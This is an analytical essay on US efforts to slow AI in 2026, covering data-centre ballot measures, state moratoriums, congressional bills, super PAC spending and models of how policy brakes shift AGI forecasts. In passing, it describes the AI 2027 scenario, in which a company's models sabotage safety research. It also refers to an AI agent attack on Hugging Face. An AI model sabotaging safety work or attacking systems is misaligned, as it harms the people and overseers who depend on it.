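Accounts of the local results differ mainly because some were written before the count was complete. The figure of 33 out of 45 comes from a tracking website, Data Centers on the Ballot, early on the morning after the election. At that point 33 restrictions had passed, six were ahead, five had no results and only one had failed, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later gave a complete count of 41 measures in ten states,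 with voters favouring limits in 40 of them.

Other totals are slightly higher. Fox 2 Detroit cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a full-year Ballotpedia tally in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. Some of the variation may come from how people count related questions, such as the four separate zoning changes that would have allowed data centres in Wilmington, Ohio, all of which voters rejected. The differences hardly affect the result, because the industry won only once in both of these tallies, as in the complete count.

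That win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a developer was already building a large data centre. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure that would have slowed industrial projects. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against it, and a councilman feared that the developer would withdraw its site from the town, which would then lose the taxes, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The result fits Collingridge's expectation that people defend a technology once they depend on it, although one small town is weak evidence.

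Elsewhere the measures varied widely in strength. Some Ohio cities banned data centres outright, while Maine voters approved a moratorium of only 180 days. The most common measure capped electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but excludes the huge sites that frontier developers want. Kansas voters adopted a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

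### Bills, water and noise

Most people who object to data centres have local reasons. When opponents in the August survey explained their views in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, including heavy water use, 15% mentioned quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

In Ohio, electricity prices seem to have mattered more than they did in that national survey. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), the environment reporter Isabel Nissley connected the vote to the wider problem of affordability. People told her they were afraid of what they would have to give up if their bills kept rising. They also complained about noise, pollution and officials who kept projects secret. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists similar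 complaints nationwide and adds concerns about how many jobs data centres create.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres represent people's anxiety about AI taking their jobs. He may be right that some voters oppose data centres to express a wider anger, since few other parts of the industry are local enough to vote on. But his organisation has an interest in that interpretation, and none of the categories of answer reported from the August survey was specifically about losing work to AI.

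Companies can deal with local complaints about data centers without slowing AI. They can pay for their own power stations, choose quieter cooling systems, or build data centers far from houses. After the election, an industry group promised more openness, more investment in local communities and no extra strain on power and water supplies. Keeping this promise might win over people worried about their bills, but it would not address the concerns of people who want to stop superintelligence.

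### How much computing the votes could remove

Local restrictions slow AI only if they leave developers with less computing power. Suppose the industry's capacity would otherwise multiply by G every year, and restrictions permanently remove a share f of it. The industry then reaches any given capacity later by

−ln(1 − f) / ln G

years. If capacity doubles every year, losing a tenth of it causes a delay of about eight weeks, and losing half causes a delay of one year.

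Local bans seem to have had little effect on data center capacity so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Even if those three were never built, companies would lose only about 6% of the expected capacity, which would set the buildout back about a month. This estimate probably misses some of the effect because it leaves out projects that developers never proposed in hostile towns. But it also exaggerates the effect by treating delayed projects as lost and ignoring the capacity companies already have.

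A developer short of computing power could also protect its training runs by serving fewer customers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for smaller projects of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of these would fit under the new caps, but replacing 2.3 gigawatts with 25-megawatt sites would take 92 of them, and connecting them for a single training run would be slow and awkward.

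The votes will also take effect slowly. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead. Harwood's data centre should need about two years from the start of construction to reach full capacity. At that pace, a site that voters rejected in November 2026 would have reached full capacity near the end of 2028 at the earliest, so rejecting it cannot slow AI before then. National Law Review notes that the restrictions make existing data centres more valuable by reducing new competition. This may strengthen the companies that already own the most capacity.

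### What a pause in Texas could do

A state can block much more data-centre capacity than a town can. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His reversal is good evidence that public anger can change policy even before an election. But the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won the election.

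The effect of a Texas moratorium depends on how much building would simply move elsewhere. If Texas accounts for a share T of planned capacity and a share m of that moves to other places, the industry loses

f = T(1 − m).

With a made-up T of 20% and no relocation, the formula above gives a delay of almost four months if capacity doubles every year. If half of the projects move, the delay is about eight weeks. A much longer delay would require several states to act together, as would happen if relocated projects met the same resistance everywhere. Trump has also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make it harder for them to avoid domestic resistance by leaving the country.

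Other states have considered similar measures. North Dakota Legislature records list 15 states where lawmakers introduced moratoriums on new data centres in the 2025–26 session, and New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June. The proposals' size thresholds range from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Minnesota and Oklahoma, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* (2026). Most cover only new construction. Wisconsin's would also stop existing data centres from operating, which could affect AI immediately but would hurt everyone who relies on them. In Ohio, campaigners are collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, so that vote could matter more than all the local votes of 2026.

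### What Congress took up first

The first response in Congress closely followed the voters' complaints. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the costs that data centres add to electricity bills. The bill would also change federal permitting. If that speeds up permits, the election could end up helping companies build more data centres, even though voters used it to reject them.

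Concern about jobs has mostly led to proposals to help workers. Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and Senator Mike Rounds also want a commission on how the labour market is changing. Both ideas could help people who lose work to AI, but neither would delay a new model.

Local anger could still restrain AI development indirectly, because voters who choose a candidate over a data centre also get that candidate's other positions. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a seat in the House with a campaign centred on opposition to local data centres, and he has also called for a pause on AI development. If many others like him win office, people worried about noise and electricity bills could elect a Congress willing to limit frontier training, even though few of them voted for that.

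## Whether restraint becomes a party issue

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, so federal limits on AI need Republican votes. Those votes may come if AI keeps dividing each party, because left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans could then support the same bill. But voters may instead adopt their party leaders' positions and make AI a lasting partisan dispute, as happened with climate change.

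The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people know little about most policies, so they take cues from politicians they trust. When party leaders agree, voters in both parties move towards the same view, but when leaders disagree, voters split too, and those who follow politics most closely split furthest. In 2008, both parties' presidential candidates promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but only eight House Republicans voted for a cap the next year, and the largest American climate law passed in 2022 with no Republican votes.

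### The two coalitions

Critics on the left distrust AI companies at least as much as the technology. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said in December that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control, WPXI reported.

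Some populist conservatives agree with them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was on the programme with Sanders at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in September, according to Roll Call. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has written AI bills with two Democrats. He was glad that the administration was already testing models informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it".

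Unions and social conservatives have taken the same side on particular questions. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Religious critics can also cite Pope Leo XIV, who wrote in an encyclical that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. YouGov (2026) showed Americans that statement without his name, and 83% agreed. Only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

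These allies can oppose the companies together more easily than they can agree on a law. Someone who fears for truck drivers' jobs may not care about the size of training runs, which is the main concern of safety groups. In December one of those groups, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

Trump leads the opposing coalition. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His allies include Speaker Johnson and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some Democrats are close to this side too. Jimmy Panetta of California, whose campaign received industry support, said he had concerns about AI but emphasised "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped pay for the campaign against strict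 rules, but in November he proposed limits on superintelligence.

### Polls by party

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 the parties were equally worried, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reproduces findings from Pew. As late as February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) described AI as not yet a partisan issue.

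Larger differences appeared later in the year. YouGov (2026) ran three of the polls below. The others come from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC survey; *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of likely voters; The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reports an Ipsos poll; and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), which covers Georgia.

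| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 (Pew) | The same | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| May 9–11, 2026 (YouGov) | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| May 29–June 1 (YouGov) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| July 25–27 (YouGov) | The same | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| September (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
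| September 15–16 (likely voters) | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| October 7–15 (Georgia) | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| October 9–13 (Ipsos) | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks. If each YouGov poll reached about 450 people from each party, chance alone could move the gap between the parties by up to nine points from one poll to the next. It moved by only seven between June and July. The later surveys also used different questions. Still, visible danger did not make Republicans more cautious, at least at first. The July poll began four days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, yet the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell by ten points.

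Answers to questions about the government also reflect what people think of whoever runs it. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The change of president is the obvious explanation. When Ipsos asks whether the government is doing enough, a Republican who says no is partly criticising Trump. That may be why the gap between the parties is 26 points on that question and only seven on whether safety or innovation matters more.

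The survey of September 15 and 16 comes closest to testing Trump's influence, because he had just dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. Most Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. Only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 77% approved of him as president. But 42% were unsure about the policy and 18% disapproved, so 69% of those with an opinion approved.

Republicans don't seem to have rallied to Trump over the next month. In the October Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. About six in ten Republicans were in the MAGA group, so about 68% of the whole party approved, almost the same share as among Republicans with an opinion in September. A better test would be to tell a random half of Republican voters that Trump opposes a rule, then ask both halves about it.

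Rivalry with China divides voters more clearly. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind China. Goddard (2026) noted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. If AI becomes a party issue, the parties may agree that it is dangerous but disagree about China.

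Neither party has won broad public trust on AI yet. In October, 26% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. The parties had been roughly level in April.

### Money for both parties

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. It spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million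 Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White had a lower count, $79 million, but covered only races for Congress.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman dropped his plan to donate a further $25 million.

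The number of winners each network backed is a poor measure of its influence. Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, with two races still uncalled, and 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The two networks together put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS (2026) summarises in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

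Among close general-election races, committees linked to Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, with $4.8 million supporting the state's Republican senator, Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Both networks run an arm for each party, so their spending gives neither party a reason to drop the issue. Technology billionaires' personal giving was more one-sided. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans. This lets Democrats attack AI companies and Republican donors at the same time, which makes the issue more partisan.

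Republicans have a reason to resist that. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Many Republican candidates distanced themselves from White House AI policy before the election, according to UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

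### The bills

Sanders and Casar introduced the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had enough staff and had written its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune systems that take at least 10^25 operations to train, or deploy any they had not yet released. The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

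The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one in New York's RAISE Act, so it would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. The new secretary could adjust the threshold every year. The length of the pause would depend on how fast the president and Senate filled the department's posts. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by appointing people quickly and having them write lenient rules.

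The ban on superintelligence would last longer, but what it covers depends on how the term is defined. Crowell & Moring list several criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. If meeting any one of them were enough, some models of late 2026 might already be illegal. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, also plans to propose banning models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

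The FRONTIER Act is less demanding and has Republican sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and others. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to have safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

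By far the strongest provision would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". On the seven-step scale, that is a power to halt training. It could have covered OpenAI's agents while they were still in a research environment. But the secretary serves the president, so the power might go unused until a later administration.

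In November Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her version would require more incident reports, make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, and leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats can pass her version in the House without his vote, but losing him would make it harder to win Republican support in the Senate.

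Other proposals have support from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley also has a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators.

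Moran also co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus plans to write AI bills and, when an incident occurs, to find out quickly what caused it, so that Congress hears from someone other than the company involved. Its more than two dozen members make up only about 6% of the House, but they could prepare a bill before an incident, as Futerman advises.

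### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, divides Congress more than audits do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to achieve an effect similar to the freeze without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

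The administration also lobbied Republican legislators. In February it told leaders of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a transparency bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The administration's opposition helped stop the bill but did not prevent Fiefia's win, perhaps because few voters knew about the dispute. Party pressure may affect Republican officeholders sooner than Republican voters.

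After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state gave in before any judge had ruled. In May it replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission said in a proposed policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

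A White House framework published in March asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have preempted state laws for three years. Later that month 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). At the same event Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies.

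The choice between a ceiling and a floor determines how much restraint a federal law adds. Let f be the strictness of the federal law and s that of a state's law. Under a ceiling, developers must meet only f, even where the state wants more. Under a floor, they must meet

max(f, s).

A federal standard that sets a floor can never weaken a state's law. One that sets a ceiling gives rules to states that have none, but it weakens state rules that are stricter than the federal standard and stops states from reacting to new dangers.

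The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California probably could not adopt the mandatory testing its experts proposed, though the emergency shutdown power might survive because it does not clearly fall into any of these areas. Trahan's rewrite instead sets a federal minimum that states could exceed, which protects states like California but removes much of the industry's reason to support a federal law.

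### Four votes or eleven

With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate than in the House, because Democrats would need a quarter of Republican senators (11) but only 18% of House Republicans (about 31).

These figures assume that every Democrat votes yes. If d Democratic senators vote no, their party needs 4 + d Republicans to end debate and 11 + d to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so Republicans who dislike a bill but don't want to vote against it can make an override slightly easier by staying away. With three of them absent, 65 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of 11. Absences don't help to end debate, which takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present. Senate Democrats could change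 the rules so that a simple majority ends debate, but overriding a veto would still take two-thirds.

Preemption makes it hard to reduce both numbers at once. Trump might sign a bill with a ceiling, since his framework asks for a national standard, and then 60 votes would be enough. But a ceiling would lose some Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. If eight Democratic senators refused a ceiling, the bill would need 12 Republicans, one more than a floor bill would need to override a veto with every Democrat's support. Those 12 might still be easier to find, because they would be voting with their president.

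| Measure | Strongest step on the scale | Republicans already behind it | Senate votes it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | None for American developers | Speaker Johnson and others | Possibly enough to override a veto |
| Federal testing, audits and incident reports | Required audit | Obernolte, Franklin, Hawley | Sixty is plausible; 67 is doubtful |
| Kill switch and shutdown orders | Halt to release | Moran | Sixty is possible after another serious incident |
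| Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Halt to training | Obernolte, Franklin | Sixty, if part of a bill Trump accepts |
| Ban on superintelligence | Ban | None of the sponsors named above | Probably fewer than 60 |

Export limits have the best chance because members of Congress can attach them to the annual defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of that bill around New Year 2021 with the support of most Republicans in both houses, though he had already lost re-election.

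Winning four Republican senators' votes for testing and reporting looks achievable. Hawley already has a bill. The Republican leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz are working on another with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though they had not published it by September. A bill that Thune supports could well reach 60 votes, but he might not challenge a veto. In November, 73 senators voted to advance the electricity bill, which shows that a veto-proof majority can form around household costs, but the vote is weak evidence of support for limits on frontier training.

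Disputes among Democrats can also delay action on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them. All bills from the old Congress expire in early January, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban will have to reintroduce them.

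Blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future needs only 41 senators who will keep debate open, or a president who will veto the bill and 34 senators who will sustain the veto. A Democratic president who favoured a pause could remove the threat of a veto, but not before January 20, 2029, and an ordinary bill would still need 60 senators to end debate. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, expects AI safety to become a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Leading the Future plans to spend in that election too, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

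## How each view changes an AGI forecast

A president who favours a pause cannot take office before January 2029, which matters a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 2028 but hardly at all to someone who expects it in 2040. Each of the three views of restraint (that it grows, that it weakens, and that it weakens and later recovers) corresponds to a different path for the hazard, which here means the yearly chance of a first strong brake.

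### One example in three orders

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is five years away if nobody slows it down, and that the yearly chances of a strong brake are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in some order. People who think restraint grows as AGI approaches would expect the chances to rise each year, while people who think resistance to brakes hardens would expect them to fall. Futerman's view implies a dip, such as 20%, 10%, 2%, 5% and 30%.

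Over the full five years the order makes no difference. The chance of getting through without a brake is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47

in any order, so the chance of at least one brake is about 53%. If AGI arrives sooner, the later years drop out and the totals separate.

| Order of the yearly chances | AGI in five years | AGI in three years | AGI in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 53% | 16% | 7% |
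| Falling | 53% | 50% | 44% |
| Dip | 53% | 29% | 28% |

The order therefore matters most when progress is fast. Someone who expects restraint to grow, and then learns that AGI is three years away instead of five, has to cut their estimated chance of a brake by more than two-thirds. Their AGI forecast moves earlier both because the technology is closer and because politics has less time to delay it. Someone who expects resistance to harden has little reason to change the political part of their forecast.

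Even in the five-year case, where the totals are equal, the timing differs. In the falling order, 83% of first brakes come in the first two years, which leaves governments time to drop them. If a government has a 20% chance of dropping a brake each year, a brake adopted in the first year has a 41% chance of lasting four more years.

### If the chances follow capability

If the five chances apply to stages of capability instead of calendar years, the chance that a brake comes before AGI is 53%, regardless of how quickly the stages pass or which chance applies to which stage.

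The Institute for Progress suggests a milder version of a conditional pause, with thresholds set in advance for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing power and staff to deploying existing AI or making the research safer.

A government without a rule already in place needs time to act, so suppose a brake takes effect one year after the decision. If each stage lasts a year, a decision in the last stage comes too late, and the chance of a timely brake is 33% in the rising order, 52% in the falling order and 33% in the dip. If progress is twice as fast, decisions in the last two stages come too late, and the chances are 16%, 50% and 29%, the same as when AGI took three calendar years. A fixed delay therefore makes the order matter again, even if politicians respond only to what AI can do.

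Estimates of the lag differ. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation estimated four to six years. After Congress passes a law, an agency needs money and staff, and then usually takes 12 to 24 months to write the detailed rule. Another reader replied that bills became law within days after the September 11 attacks and during COVID. A forecaster can account for both by assuming a short lag for emergency halts and a long one for detailed audit rules.

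The chance that policy slows AI will depend partly on the political calendar, however fast AI improves. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the November results made major action by Congress more likely, despite the president's veto. He also expects more measures to win support in both parties as concern grows. He thinks one measure might already be popular enough. It would require companies to stop foreign theft of their models before they train more powerful ones. That would be a conditional halt to training, justified by rivalry with China.

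A mixed model can include both influences. Let u be the yearly chance that comes from the calendar, v the chance that comes with each stage of capability, and s the number of stages per year. When the chances are small, the yearly hazard is roughly

u + vs.

Suppose u and v are both 5%. If five stages take five years, the hazard is 10% a year and the total chance of a timely brake is 41%. If they take one year, the hazard is 30% a year and the total chance falls to 30%. If the hazard were instead 10% a year at any speed, the same speedup would cut the total chance much further, to 10%.

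### Dates that assume no brakes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now gives forecast dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, its supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for political slowdowns, but its forecasters had hardly thought about them, and some had assumed there would be none. They decided that a date assuming no slowdowns was more informative than one that tried to average over many possible policies.

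AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. That could come before AGI. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier in its next update.

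One of its methods is simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. The time left is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months.

That gives spring 2028, counting from summer 2026. The formula has no term for a law or a pause, so a reader who expects either has to add one.

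How much time to add to a forecast depends on the brake. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. With Kokotajlo's doubling time, a nine-month-old model gives programmers about 29% of the extra speed they would get from the newest model. The rule would therefore cut programmers' speed by about a third when the newest model doubles it, and by about two-thirds when the newest model multiplies it by 20. In the group's own modelling, the rule also has larger effects when progress is fast. Limits on the share of computing power used for research add most of their delay earlier, when AI is less capable.

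*AI 2027* includes the political decision in its scenario. As Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the leading company sees signs that its models are sabotaging safety research, and a former employee leaks a memo about them. A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to keep racing, and the scenario has one ending for each result. Slowing down gains only a few months, because China has stolen the company's model and is close behind. The team tried to write a happy ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

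This structure puts most of the chance of a brake into one vote shortly before superintelligence, which makes the story clear but gives little information about the chance in other months. Lifland described a related problem with scenarios. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. A brake could easily be such an event.

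Forecasters with very short timelines often set the same condition. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives a median forecast for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". He concludes that in many cases where companies fail to make their AI safe, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowing within six to 12 months. He therefore recommends lobbying AI companies and California, and turning to Washington if an incident occurs that is about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

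Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the current pace continued, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. In the November interview, he also asked companies to halt some of their work on making AI more capable. If they do, and superintelligence hasn't arrived a year later, that won't show his forecast was wrong.

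### AGI that exists but is not in use

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, separates the date of AGI from the date of its effects. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and, assuming no international pause, gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 50% chance that it will then take more than ten years before AI actually does half of those jobs.

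Regulation accounts for almost all of that chance. Alexander still expects AI to win approval gradually, since it can prove itself in jobs that need no permission. Even the driverless-taxi company Waymo, he notes, has been delayed by regulation for only about five years. His median estimate of the gap between AGI and AI that is smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields is four years. Someone who judged progress toward AGI from employment figures might therefore think it was far away even after companies had built systems well beyond it.

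### What surveys of researchers mix together

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Together, about two-thirds put AGI no later than late 2031, which is earlier than Alexander's median, though his definition is stricter about jobs. About half said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

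Nearly 40% of the researchers wanted development slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. With only 103 people, random error alone could move such a figure by about ten points. The survey measured what researchers want, which is weak evidence of what governments will do.

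Dates from surveys are also hard to interpret unless the question includes an assumption about policy. One researcher may choose "six to ten years" because the science is hard, and another because she expects a pause. A new law should change only the second researcher's answer.

### Direct forecasts of a brake

Few people have forecast policy brakes directly, and most of the questions they answered had early deadlines. In Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), 47 forecasters gave a licensing requirement a 0.1% chance before 2026. Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, a thinly traded play-money market, had an earlier price of 21%. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* gave a federal law that substantively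 regulates AI a 1% chance by the same deadline, and Congress passed no such law.

Forecasts for 2026 were higher, but their terms were broad, so they don't measure the chance of a halt to training. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gives the terms of a market on the betting site Polymarket. A federal law would count if it limited training or only kept AI out of certain applications. Orrery showed the price at 26 to 28 cents in the spring, which implies a chance of roughly 27%. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* gave a 35% chance of a binding federal law or rule on models as dangerous as Mythos 5, though very few people had traded on it.

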